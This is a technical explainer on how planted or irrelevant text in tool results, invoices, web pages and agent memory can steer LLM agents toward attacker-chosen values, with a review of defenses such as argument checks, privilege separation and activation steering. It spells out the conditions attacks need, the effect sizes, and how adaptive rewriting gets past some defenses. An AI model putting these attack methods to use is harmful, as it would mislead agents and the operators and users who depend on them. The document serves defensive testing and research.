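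Choosing the best trigger from a large set inflates its apparent effect further. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless triggers once each on 225 problems, and the model's true error rate is 1.5% with every trigger. About two times in three, the best trigger will appear to at least double the error rate. In the instructions for its *CatAttack* code, Collinear AI tells users to review the generated triggers by hand and keep the best ones before the evaluation. Evaluating those triggers on new problems removes the inflation from this first choice, but reporting only the best result inflates the effect again.

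According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a later version of the study used 1,000 school mathematics problems and found that errors became up to 700% more likely in some models. This is the largest of several results, and models rarely fail on such easy problems. If a model usually gets 0.5% wrong, a 700% increase would raise its error rate to 4%.

The triggers may also make responses longer, and so more expensive, even when the answer doesn't change. With triggers added, R1's responses more than doubled in length on 16% of the problems, and o1's did on 10%. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's responses to an unchanged problem also vary in length.

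### Sorting the wrong answers

CatAttack's published examples include three kinds of wrong answer. In a geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 answered 175 when given the question about 175. In a problem about a shop's monthly revenue, the answer changed from $4,000 to $4,625 after the advice about saving 20%. The shop needs $2,500 a month to recover its costs, and dividing that by 0.8 before adding $1,500 in expenses gives $4,625. In a problem about coin flips, the answer changed from 7/128 to 7/32 after the remark about cats, which contains no number.

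A tester can sort wrong answers in a similar way:

| Wrong answer | Example | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the inserted string | 175 | Copying, or treating the string as a hint | Put a different number in the same place, then put both in a neutral sentence |
| Follows from a calculation with the inserted material | $4,625 | Reasoning about the material | Change 20% to 30% and see whether the answer becomes about $5,071 |
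| Leaves out a necessary fact | $150 for the invoice | Losing the relevant text | Replace the added material with filler of the same length |
| Answers a different question | $40 for the invoice | Misreading the task | Ask people whether the material seems relevant, or tell the model that it isn't |
| None of these | 7/32 | Possibly an ordinary error | Repeat the original problem many times |

A match with the inserted string does not prove entrainment. R1's explanation for answering 175 was that the problem suggested an answer near that number, so the model seems to have used the question as evidence. If "Form 175" in a page footer had the same effect, copying would be a much better explanation.

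If a model mentions the distractor when explaining a wrong answer, that is weaker evidence that the distractor contributed to the error than if the answer itself matches the distractor. In tests of models that read images, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) found that explanations of wrong answers mentioned the distractor far more often than explanations of correct ones. This suggests that the distractor contributed to the errors, but a model may also mention irrelevant material while explaining a mistake it would have made anyway.

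The inserted string should also be one that the model is unlikely to produce by accident. GSM-DC uses only remainders after division by five, so its answers are all between 0 and 4, and many wrong answers would match an inserted number by chance. Matches were easier to interpret when Zaremba and colleagues tried to make the model answer 42 to arithmetic problems instead of solving them. But their attackers could write anything in the block, including instructions, so a success would not necessarily show entrainment.

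A swap test can estimate what share of the extra errors the attacker controls. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 trials without added text and 100 mistakes in 1,000 trials with a footer that contains the number 51907. Twelve of the 100 wrong answers are 51907. When the footer contains a different number, the model still answers 51907 four times. The footer caused 80 extra mistakes, but only about 8 wrong answers were 51907 because the attacker chose that number.

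## Judging whether an attacker can exploit it in an agent

No published experiment appears to have shown that a string can steer an agent to a target the attacker chose merely by appearing in the agent's input. Agents act on false claims, sometimes in most cases tested, and faulty tool output makes them fail more often. But the experiment closest to an entrainment attack, which planted biased examples in an agent's memory, had little effect on the strongest model tested: at most about 1 answer in 100 moved towards the chosen option. An operator therefore has to judge the risk from the conditions such an attack needs, and then test its own agent.

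### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker controls only some text in a tool result, a document or the agent's memory. They can't change the user's request, the agent's standing instructions, the model or the tools. A supplier who sends an invoice is in this position, as is anyone who can post a product review or edit a shared document.

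Studies differ in how much power they give the attacker, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker publish web pages and assumes that the search engine will return them. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker intercept and rewrite whatever the agent's tools return. An attacker who can only write the footer of an invoice has much less power than that.

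Attacks also differ in their aim. In a targeted attack, the agent pays a particular account, calls a particular tool or recommends a particular product. In an untargeted attack, it makes mistakes, takes longer or costs more to run.

### Instructions, claims and mere presence

Text can influence an agent through an instruction, a claim or the mere presence of a string. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference between instructions and claims with a website that sells airline tickets. The page could instruct agents to ignore cheaper competitors. It could also falsely promise to refund 90% of the price, which is a claim with no instruction in it, but an agent will buy the ticket if it believes the promise.

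An attacker can mislead a system with accurate claims, which fact-checking would not catch. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) describes an attacker who posts accurate but one-sided passages on open websites, so that these passages crowd out other views when a system retrieves documents on the topic. For example, passages about whether cryptocurrency is a safe investment might report only the large gains of early investors.

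Text can affect an agent by its mere presence, without any such content. Suppose an agent reads supplier invoices and enters each invoice's reference in a payment form. The real reference, INV-20618, is at the top of the page. A tester adds "Form DEMO-7315" to the footer, a harmless marker that matches nothing in the accounting system. The footer contains no instructions and no information about the payment. If the agent enters this marker in the reference field more often than it would enter another marker put in the same place, the marker's presence has had an effect.

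Most attack texts combine these influences. For example, a fake review that praises a product also mentions its name, so the review's success doesn't show how much the name contributed. A control passage could mention the product equally often in neutral sentences.

### Four conditions for an attack by presence

A string can steer an agent to a chosen target by presence alone only if four conditions hold:

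1. The agent reads the text.
2. The right answer leads the attacker's string by a small margin.
3. The string fits the field that the agent is filling in.
4. Nothing catches the wrong value before it takes effect.

The margin and the fit together determine how often the agent chooses the string after reading it. The overall success rate is then:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{not caught} \mid \text{chosen})$$

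As an invented example, suppose the invoice agent reads the footer on 80% of invoices, enters the marker on 0.1% of those, and the accounting software accepts 10% of wrong references. The attack would then succeed on 0.008% of invoices, or 1 in 12,500. A test of the model alone would measure only the 0.1%.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent never read the attacker's text, not that it resisted the attack. Zhan and colleagues planted fake papers in a citation database and counted how often agents opened one. Llama-3-70B did so in 5.6% of runs, but it had used the tools enough to be at risk in only 8 of 450 runs, and it opened a fake paper in 7 of those 8.

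The margin matters most once the agent has read the text. Niu and colleagues found that mentioning a random word raised its logit by an average of 4.33 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. If a planted one-token string gained the same amount, and only the string and the right answer were plausible, the chance of the wrong answer would be:

| Gap before the string is added | Chance of the wrong answer before | Chance after |
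|---|---|---|
| 15 logits | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 43,000 |
| 10 logits | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 290 |
| 5 logits | 1 in 150 | 1 in 3 |

These chances assume that the software samples from the model's probabilities. Some agents always take the most likely token instead. For them, the chance would be zero in all three rows, because the right answer is still the most likely. But if a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, such an agent makes the same mistake every time it receives the same prompt.

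An irrelevant string is a plausible substitute for the correct value only if it fits the field. "Telescope" would be an unlikely invoice reference, and a form that requires a date would reject DEMO-7315. But an attacker can often find out what a valid value looks like. A supplier, for example, knows the format of its own invoice numbers.

### Identifiers, estimates, tool choices and free text

Identifiers such as account numbers give an attacker the most control, but they usually have the widest margin because the right value is normally in the input and the request indicates which one to use. The margin may nearly disappear if the right value is missing. For example, if an invoice has a blank reference field and a footer that contains DEMO-7315, that string is the only candidate. If the agent enters it, the supplier has chosen the value, whether the agent copied it through entrainment or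 mistook it for the reference.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how agents fill in such values. They collected 600 correct runs for each of four models, all now old, and repeated them with 15 kinds of changes to the input. The table gives the share of repeated runs in which a value no longer matched the task:

| Model | Similar-looking information added | Field names restyled | First value removed from the request |
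|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.7% | 18.8% to 19.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5% | 19.3% to 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 11.7% | 6.8% to 9.0% | 41.7% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 4.2% | 0.7% to 0.8% | 55.2% |

Restyling field names, such as by adding underscores, shouldn't affect any value, so the errors models make after this change give a rough baseline. Compared with that baseline, the similar-looking information had almost no effect on the two GPT models and a modest effect on the other two. Removing the right value had a far larger effect on all four. However, Xiong and colleagues added the distracting information to the user's request, which an outside attacker can't edit, and the table doesn't show whether the wrong values came from that information.

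Numerical estimates are easier to influence because many nearby answers are plausible. If the agent has to forecast next month's spending, $10,200 and $10,400 may be almost equally likely. An attacker could also profit from a small shift, for example if the estimate sets a budget, so the agent doesn't have to copy the attacker's number exactly. But in Jhang's experiment, supposedly random numbers had little average effect on the estimates of recent strong models, even though the prompt asked the models to consider them.

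The agent's choice of tool is more limited, since the surrounding software normally rejects any name that isn't on the agent's list. An attacker could at most get the agent to switch from one available tool to another, such as from one that drafts a payment to one that sends it. The margin between the two tools is small only when both seem suitable.

Planted content linked to tool names can spread through an agent system. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that contamination rose from 40% to 75% along a four-stage pipeline and fell to 0% when the researchers removed the link to names in the tool registry. But the planted content was meaningful, so the experiment doesn't show that a name alone has this effect. A registry is also outside this threat model unless outsiders can add tools to it.

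Many wordings are acceptable in free text, such as a summary of customer reviews, so a stray product name could easily appear there. It would usually do little harm, because a reader has to act on it first. The risk is greater if another program extracts names or links from the summary and uses them automatically.

### Failures that nobody chose

Agents make many mistakes when tools return poor or irrelevant output, even if nobody is trying to steer them. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. The tools timed out, returned values in an unexpected format or contradicted each other, but the agent could always recover, for instance by retrying or checking another source. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. The experiment has no attacker and tests none of the three kinds of influence, but it shows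 that a wrong value in an agent's output is weak evidence of an attack.

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added disturbances to existing tests of customer service, everyday tasks and search. They ran 24 model configurations, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Some disturbances changed the user's messages, for example by making them ambiguous or contradictory. Others made tools fail or return results with missing data, errors or a lot of irrelevant text. Success fell by an average of 20.8% in relative terms. GPT-5.2's score on the customer service test fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with disturbed tool results and to 0.72 with disturbed user messages.

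The average combines the effects of misleading claims, missing data and irrelevant text, so it is weak evidence of how much the mere presence of irrelevant text matters. When Wang and colleagues separated the types, failed tool calls did the most damage, lowering the average score to 0.31, while redundant text had a relatively mild effect. The disturbances were also harsher than ordinary stray text, because the researchers had tuned the program that wrote them to make OpenAI's o3 fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They scored only whether the agent did the task properly, so the results don't show whether an attacker could have chosen which mistakes it made.

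For most models, disturbances in the middle of a task did more harm than those at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end. A test that adds stray text only to the first tool result could therefore underestimate the harm.

### Claims that lead to a chosen outcome

False claims can lead agents to recommend a product or service the attacker chose, though models differ widely in how often they do so. Chen and colleagues gave search agents 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they replaced one to three of the ten search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service, and checked whether the agent recommended it. Across six versions of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product or service, GPT-5.4-mini did so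 in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

These attacks worked mainly through claims. Chen and colleagues hid text in parts of a page that human visitors don't see. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded on 1 of 44 questions (2.3%), while hidden statements presented as evidence succeeded on 8 (18.2%). Averaged over all 13 models, the hidden evidence succeeded in only 2.4% of cases, although it both named the target and argued for it. Naming the target without arguing for it would presumably work no better.

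Another result from the same study counts against mere presence as the main cause. On Gemini 3 Flash, showing the agent two or three copies of one promotional page worked no better than showing one, although each copy mentioned the target again. When separate pages seemed to agree, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The model seems to have responded to apparent agreement rather than the number of mentions. However, a single mention might produce most of the entrainment, in which case extra copies would add little.

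An agent's recommendation can lead to action when it suggests software to install. Chen and colleagues invented add-ons for AI agents and created three sources that recommended each one. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 and GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. But in 8 of 10 related cases without an attack, Claude rejected a real agent platform or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. An operator that measured only successful attacks would miss those errors.

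Schlichtkrull tested whether agents pass misleading documents on to their users. In each of 60 scenarios, with subjects such as fake charities and useless products, a model decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary. The 19 models each included between 61.7% and 98.3% of these documents. The test figures cover only misleading documents, so they don't measure how often the models would have accepted honest ones. When the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document and a warning about its source, 18 of the 19 models included at most 10%. That remedy can't be applied to a bare string such as "Form DEMO-7315", which makes no claim to refute.

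Zhan and colleagues tested a targeted and an untargeted attack on the same agents. In the targeted attack, half of the passages that an agent retrieved to check a factual claim were false. Five models from 2026 gave a confident wrong verdict in 42.5% of cases on average, ranging from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Older models were wrong in 5% to 15% of cases without false passages, so the false passages probably caused most of the newer models' errors.

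The untargeted version used fake papers that cited each other in a loop. The same five models entered the loop in 72.7% of runs on average, and wasted 35.9% of their steps through the database there. The attacker can slow the agent down and make it cost more to run, but doesn't control its final answer. This attack also relies on the false claim that the papers exist and cite each other.

### Biased examples in memory

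The nearest test of presence is in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026). The agent answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could draw on stored examples from earlier conversations. The attacker added five examples in which the correct answer was always option C. These examples contained no false statements about the later questions, so false information about the answers could not explain any increase in the choice of C.

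The published percentages imply 110 questions on machine learning, 58 on cybersecurity and 98 on networking. The table converts the changes into numbers of answers:

| Model | Extra choices of C: machine learning | Cybersecurity | Networking | Share of all 266 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Phi3-14B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.1% |

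The largest increase for GPT-5.4 Mini was 1.02 percentage points, or one question in 98. For Phi3-14B, an older and weaker model, it was 8.62 points, or five questions in 58. The models never chose C less often, which suggests a real but small effect. But one or two answers could easily change by chance between runs, and Sakib and Das did not run a swap test, which would compare the examples with a matching set that favored another option.

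Phi3-14B's results fit the condition about small margins. Its accuracy without the attack was 94.5% in machine learning, 83.7% in networking and 60.3% in cybersecurity, and the increase in C was largest where the accuracy was lowest. These are only three data points, and Gemma2-9B doesn't show the same pattern.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text merely being present, because a model could infer from five consistent examples that C is usually right. The letter C also appears in every question, so the attack didn't introduce a new string. An attacker who can write only an invoice footer couldn't normally add five complete examples to memory.

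Sakib and Das found larger effects when the attacker responded to the agent's first answer and encouraged it to switch to C. The increase reached 12.07 points for Phi3-14B but only 1.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini. That attack uses instructions and claims, and requires a conversation with the agent.

### Whether the agent recovers from a bad start

An agent that works in steps has several chances to notice a mistake, but the early ones seem to matter most. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that draft a plan, call a tool and revise the plan after seeing the result. They gave GPT-5.1 agents 112 tasks, such as judging a financial product, and used three existing attacks to bias the plan. The agents could always find evidence against the attacker's preferred conclusion.

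The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the biased plans. The second corrected 12.8% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7.1% of the rest. Together, these rates leave:

$$0.54 \times 0.872 \times 0.929 \approx 0.44$$

About 44% of the biases therefore survived all three rounds, which matches the 43.5% success rate Zang and colleagues report for the final decisions.

The falling rates don't prove that later feedback is weaker, because the easiest cases may have been corrected first. To address this, the researchers forced the bias to survive one round at a time. Doing so raised the final success rate by 29.9 percentage points in the first round, 9.0 in the second and 3.8 in the third. But these results don't rule out the same explanation. The first round corrects 46% of all cases, the second about 7% and the third about 3%, so blocking the first would have the largest effect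 even if the remaining cases were just harder.

Varying when the biased material arrived gives better evidence. The attacks succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the agent saw the material before planning, but in 29.9% when it saw the material after the third round. In every version, the agent had the same number of feedback rounds left after seeing the material. The agent had collected more evidence by the later point, which may explain part of the difference.

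Retained history also helped the bias persist. The attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 30.7% when each round received only the task and the previous round instead of the full history. Giving the agent all the available evidence against the attacker's conclusion lowered the rate to 18.3%.

All three attacks used instructions or slanted material, so these results don't show that a stray string would persist. But if the invoice agent writes the marker DEMO-7315 into its notes at an early step, later prompts will contain it as part of the agent's own work. A test should follow the task to the end and record where the marker first appears.

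### Small effects repeated many times

A success rate that seems negligible for one invoice may not be negligible for an attacker who can try often. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a 0.1% effect and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$. About 3,000 attempts would raise it to 95%. Failed attempts may also go unnoticed, because a form number that has no effect looks like an ordinary footer. A hidden instruction is more likely to reveal the attack, even when it fails.

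Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the marker succeeds 10% of the time on 1 invoice in 100 and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, and an attacker who sends 1,000 unrelated invoices has the same 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who sends one invoice 1,000 times has only about a 1% chance, because the marker can succeed only if that invoice is one of the vulnerable ones.

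Retries within one task aren't independent either. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and make later errors more likely. To take invented numbers, if a task has five steps and each goes wrong 2% of the time, the first attempt succeeds with probability $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$. If the leftover text raises the error rate to 5% per step, a retry succeeds only 77% of the time. The model covers ordinary failures rather than attacks, but an agent that has written the marker once might also be more likely to write it again, so a tester should count complete tasks rather than individual retries.

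Checking the result greatly reduces the risk even when an attack rarely succeeds. If the accounting software catches 99% of wrong references, a 0.1% success rate falls to 0.001%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts falls from 63% to 1%.

The same level of safety would be hard to demonstrate by testing the model alone. If about 1,000 trials produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that 1,000 attempts carry no more than a 1% risk, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a success.

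## Reducing exposure and checking the result

The most dependable defenses restrict what an agent can do with a planted string, because a restriction works no matter why the agent chose the string. Filtering, training and changes inside the model only make the wrong choice less likely. No published study appears to have tested any of these defenses against text that merely mentions a target. The existing evidence comes from tests of prompt injection or of how irrelevant material affects accuracy, so operators need to test their own agents.

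### Giving the agent less to read

The simplest step is to remove text that the task doesn't need. If the invoice agent needs only a reference, an amount and a due date, ordinary code can pass on those three fields and discard the footer. This works only when the tool returns labeled fields rather than a page of free text.

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) use a language model to extract data from free text. When the agent calls a tool, the model first specifies the expected data, including their format and limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. It then extracts only the data that fit. When a task needs a long passage, such as an email to summarize, another module checks whether the passage triggers a tool call and, if so, has the model remove the words responsible.

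With both modules, the strongest of three injection attacks succeeded at most 0.53% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% without a defense. But the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. With no attack, Qwen3-32B's completion rate fell from 84% to 45%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 62% to 48%.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong value in the right format can get through, for example if a page lists the attacker's email address as a doctor's. A string that contains no claim might also get through, because the extracting model reads the whole invoice and could pick DEMO-7315 as the reference.

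Builders can also shorten the list of tools the agent sees. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) have developers record what information each tool needs and produces. Software then finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the agent only the next one. To move an appointment, the agent first sees only the calendar search tool, then sees the update tool once the search has returned the event's ID. On 102 synthetic tasks, this method cut the number of visible tools from 100 to one and token use by about 90%. A stray tool name then can't divert the agent to another tool, but the agent still fills in the arguments itself.

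### Separating extraction from decisions

A stricter design has one model read outside text and a separate model take actions without seeing that text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list pass between the two. Its shopping agent, for example, reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. No injection attacks succeeded in the paper's case studies of shopping, scheduling and bug fixing.

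The design in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also requires a minimum and maximum for every number. It allows free text only if the user approves each answer after seeing the question and the source. Reviewing each answer takes time, and a busy user might approve a plausible but wrong reference.

These restrictions block commands but not misleading numbers. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false data from the attacks they try to stop, and a number passed between the models can still act as an anchor.

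Identifiers are harder to restrict because there are too many to list. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a pattern in which the acting model handles only a placeholder, and ordinary code substitutes the real value when the action runs. The acting model therefore can't mistype an account number or replace it with another one from the page. But if the reading model chose the value, it may have chosen the wrong one. It is safer for code to look up the account number in the company's own records, using the supplier the user named.

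### Checking arguments before the agent acts

Software can also check each sensitive argument just before the agent acts. In the system from *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and sets a rule for each sensitive argument. The rule may fix the value or require it to appear in the request, in the user's protected records or in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named. Ordinary code then blocks any call that breaks a rule.

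If a customer asks for a refund on order 48213, the rule can allow only that order number. The software will then block a refund on order 51907, whether the agent chose it because of entrainment, a false claim or an injected instruction. But if the customer asks for a refund on "my last order", the rule might accept any order in the customer's records, including 51907. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that outside text can still steer the agent's choice among accepted values.

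On AgentDyn, a test of agents under prompt injection, an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time. With the ROPE defense, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. With DRIFT, another defense that holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, the agent completed only 18.3% of its tasks.

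In 96 of 411 attack-free tasks, ROPE blocked a call and the task then failed. In 83 of those 96, the right value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written, so ROPE had no trusted source for it. In one case, it blocked payment of an electricity bill because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. A company whose agent pays invoices under ROPE would first have to store its suppliers' account numbers in protected records.

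The checks also miss harm outside the guarded arguments. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded in the main tests, 23 worked through the agent's reply to the user and 21 through the text of messages to legitimate recipients. In the other 7, the user had let outside text alone determine a sensitive value.

Security also depends on the model that sets the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 set them in the main tests. When Gemini-3-Flash replaced it, the rules were looser and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues then prevented the model from loosening any default rule. No attack succeeded after that, but with the cheaper rule-setting models the agent completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

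### Recording an estimate first

A numerical estimate can't be checked against a list of correct values, but it can be compared with one the agent made from trusted data before reading any outside text. Suppose an agent forecasts spending of $10,000, then reads suppliers' pages and raises the forecast to $11,500. Software that allows changes of up to 5% would send this 15% increase to a person for review.

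No published study appears to have tested this method. The software should store the first estimate outside the prompt, where it can't become an anchor. The method requires an extra model call, still permits shifts of up to 5%, and helps little when most of the evidence comes from outside. But it protects the first estimate completely, whereas telling models to restate every number removed only about a tenth of the anchoring effect in Kraishan's experiment.

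### Filtering by relevance

A relevance filter scores passages by how closely they match the request and drops the lowest-scoring ones. Kukreja and colleagues argue that such curation becomes more important as models grow. A filter can remove menus, advertisements and unrelated documents, but it tends to keep misleading passages that closely match the request. Lee and colleagues grouped distractors by their similarity to the question and found that the most similar ones, which a similarity-based filter would keep, did the most harm.

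They also tried three methods in which a language model refines the prompt or organizes the context. These gave little protection, removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. One reason may be that the organizing model reads the same noise.

Most filters also keep or drop whole passages. An invoice is relevant to a payment, so such a filter would keep all of it, including the footer with the attacker's string.

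### Rewarding the use of relevant text

Training can teach a model to find the useful text among distractors. The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it used the right passage, remembered the answer or guessed. Lee and colleagues add a reward called RARE. The model copies or paraphrases the text it identifies as helpful into a marked section of its reasoning. Another model compares that section with a reference passage, and a match earns the extra reward.

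The table shows average scores on NoisyBench before training, after training with the answer reward alone, and after adding RARE:

| Model | Added text | Before | Answer reward | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Near-match | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 11.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Near-match | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
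| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Near-match | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Lee and colleagues report that RARE raises Qwen3-4B's average score with a random document by 55%, to 55.5. But the harmonic mean of the 11 underlying scores is 44.6, a gain of 25%. The 8B model's apparent fourfold improvement on near-matches is also misleading, because much of it comes from one score that rose from 0.8 to 7.2. The arithmetic mean rose only from 26.8 to 42.4.

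RARE outperformed the answer reward in every case, but by at most 2.1 points for the 30B model. Ordinary training on example answers from the same data lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 29% to 41%. A larger model is not a substitute for training, because robustness in the Qwen3 family improved with size but was nearly the same at 14B and 32B.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B tool-using model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. The training removed about 27% of the accuracy loss from misleading descriptions and about 27% of the loss from failed tool calls, even though it had not included failed calls.

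Both studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether training makes a model less likely to copy an attacker's string. RARE also rewards copying from the context, so it is especially important to check what a model trained with it copies.

### Steering the model away from injected instructions

Operators who run their own models can also mask attention heads to target copying directly. In Liu and Chu's tests, however, masking the shared heads removed only about half of the entrainment.

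Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, instead changes how the model represents text from tools. As a model reads, it holds a vector of numbers for each token. Russinovich compares these vectors in cases where the model followed an injected instruction and cases where it resisted. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$, which CounterSteer subtracts from the vector $h$ of every token in a tool result:

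$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma d \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the vectors along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The formula does not change the vector's length. CounterSteer applies this change to all tool results, so an attacker has no detector to evade.

Russinovich separates three outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Result with CounterSteer |
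|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | The agent calls a tool the attacker chose | An adaptive search broke 3 of 18 samples |
| Altered argument | The agent calls the right tool with the attacker's value | An adaptive search broke 13 of 18 samples, compared with all 18 without a defense |
| Contamination | Injected text leaks into a call the attacker did not target | Rare outside one set of tests, where the scoring also gave false alarms without an attack |

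On AgentDojo, another prompt-injection test, CounterSteer lowered the attack success rate across five models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93–100% of their usual task completion. But models could reason less well about the altered text. In separate tests, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points.

CounterSteer is weakest against attacks that alter the arguments of a tool call, such as planting an account number. The most successful attacks were bland corrections to a value. CounterSteer reduced the success of attacks that claimed authority by 65% to 79%, but reduced the success of plain instructions by only 34%. A string with no instruction may give the method even less to suppress. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with checks on where arguments come from, such as ROPE.

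### Strings with no command or claim

A detector that looks for instructions won't find any in "Form DEMO-7315". The module that Yu and colleagues use for long passages would probably let it through too, because a form number doesn't normally trigger a tool call. More persuasive data can also evade such defenses. In Russinovich's adaptive tests on banking tasks, the winning attack was a fake line on a bill.

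Fact-checking can't catch a bare number on a form either, because there is no claim to verify. A warning that the source is untrustworthy doesn't need a claim, and it worked better than a fact-check in all 19 models Schlichtkrull tested. But a company can't treat all its suppliers as untrustworthy, and a general warning wouldn't show which number on an invoice is wrong.

### Testing the defense

An operator should repeat the swap test with and without the defense, using tasks that weren't used to build it. In Russinovich's experiments, an alternative version of CounterSteer did better in every comparison during development but worse on the final test, so he rejected it.

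The tester should also know how the defense works and try to defeat it. If the defense checks arguments, for example, the tester could target a value that the check accepts, such as another order in the same customer's records. Changing the string's format, position and number of copies may reveal other weaknesses. Ma and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrote injected instructions to get past each defense. With Qwen3-235B, this raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect against ROPE, because rewording an instruction doesn't give the attacker's value a trusted source. The tester should develop attacks on one set of tasks and count successes on another.

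A defense that stopped the agent from copying anything would pass the swap test but make the agent useless. To check for this, the tester can put DEMO-7315 in the footer of some invoices and use it as the real reference on others. The agent should ignore it in the footer but copy it exactly from the reference field. Detecting a fall in correct copying from 99% to 97%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 760 independent invoices in each group by the usual sample-size approximation.

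### How much a test without failures proves

Suppose the operator runs 300 independent trials and the attack never succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is about 1% for 300 trials and about 0.1% for 3,000. An agent that handles 1,000 invoices a day could therefore pass the larger test and still make about one such mistake a day if every invoice contained an attack.

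These limits are one-sided. Russinovich uses a two-sided 95% interval, which is slightly more cautious. In one result, none of 141 attacks succeeded, and the upper limit was 2.7%.

If the 300 trials are ten runs of each of 30 tasks, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 81 independent trials, and the limit rises to roughly 3.6%.

The operator must also fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test, so a team that runs the test up to 14 times has about an even chance of getting a pass.

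### Signs of false reassurance

A defense can lower the entrainment shift without changing any action. If the right answer leads the distractor by only 1 logit, a defense that halves the shift from 4 to 2 still leaves the distractor ahead, and an agent that always takes the most likely token makes the same mistake. Other encouraging results can also mislead:

| Result | What it may hide | What to check |
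|---|---|---|
| No attack succeeds | The agent has stopped acting, or never read the string | Ordinary task completion and logs of what the agent read |
| A detector catches every attack | Every attack contained an instruction | Bare strings in ordinary text |
| The average success rate is low | A few tasks fail often | Results for each task, especially those with close alternatives |
| The agent rejects every planted string | It also rejects legitimate values | Exact copying of correct values |

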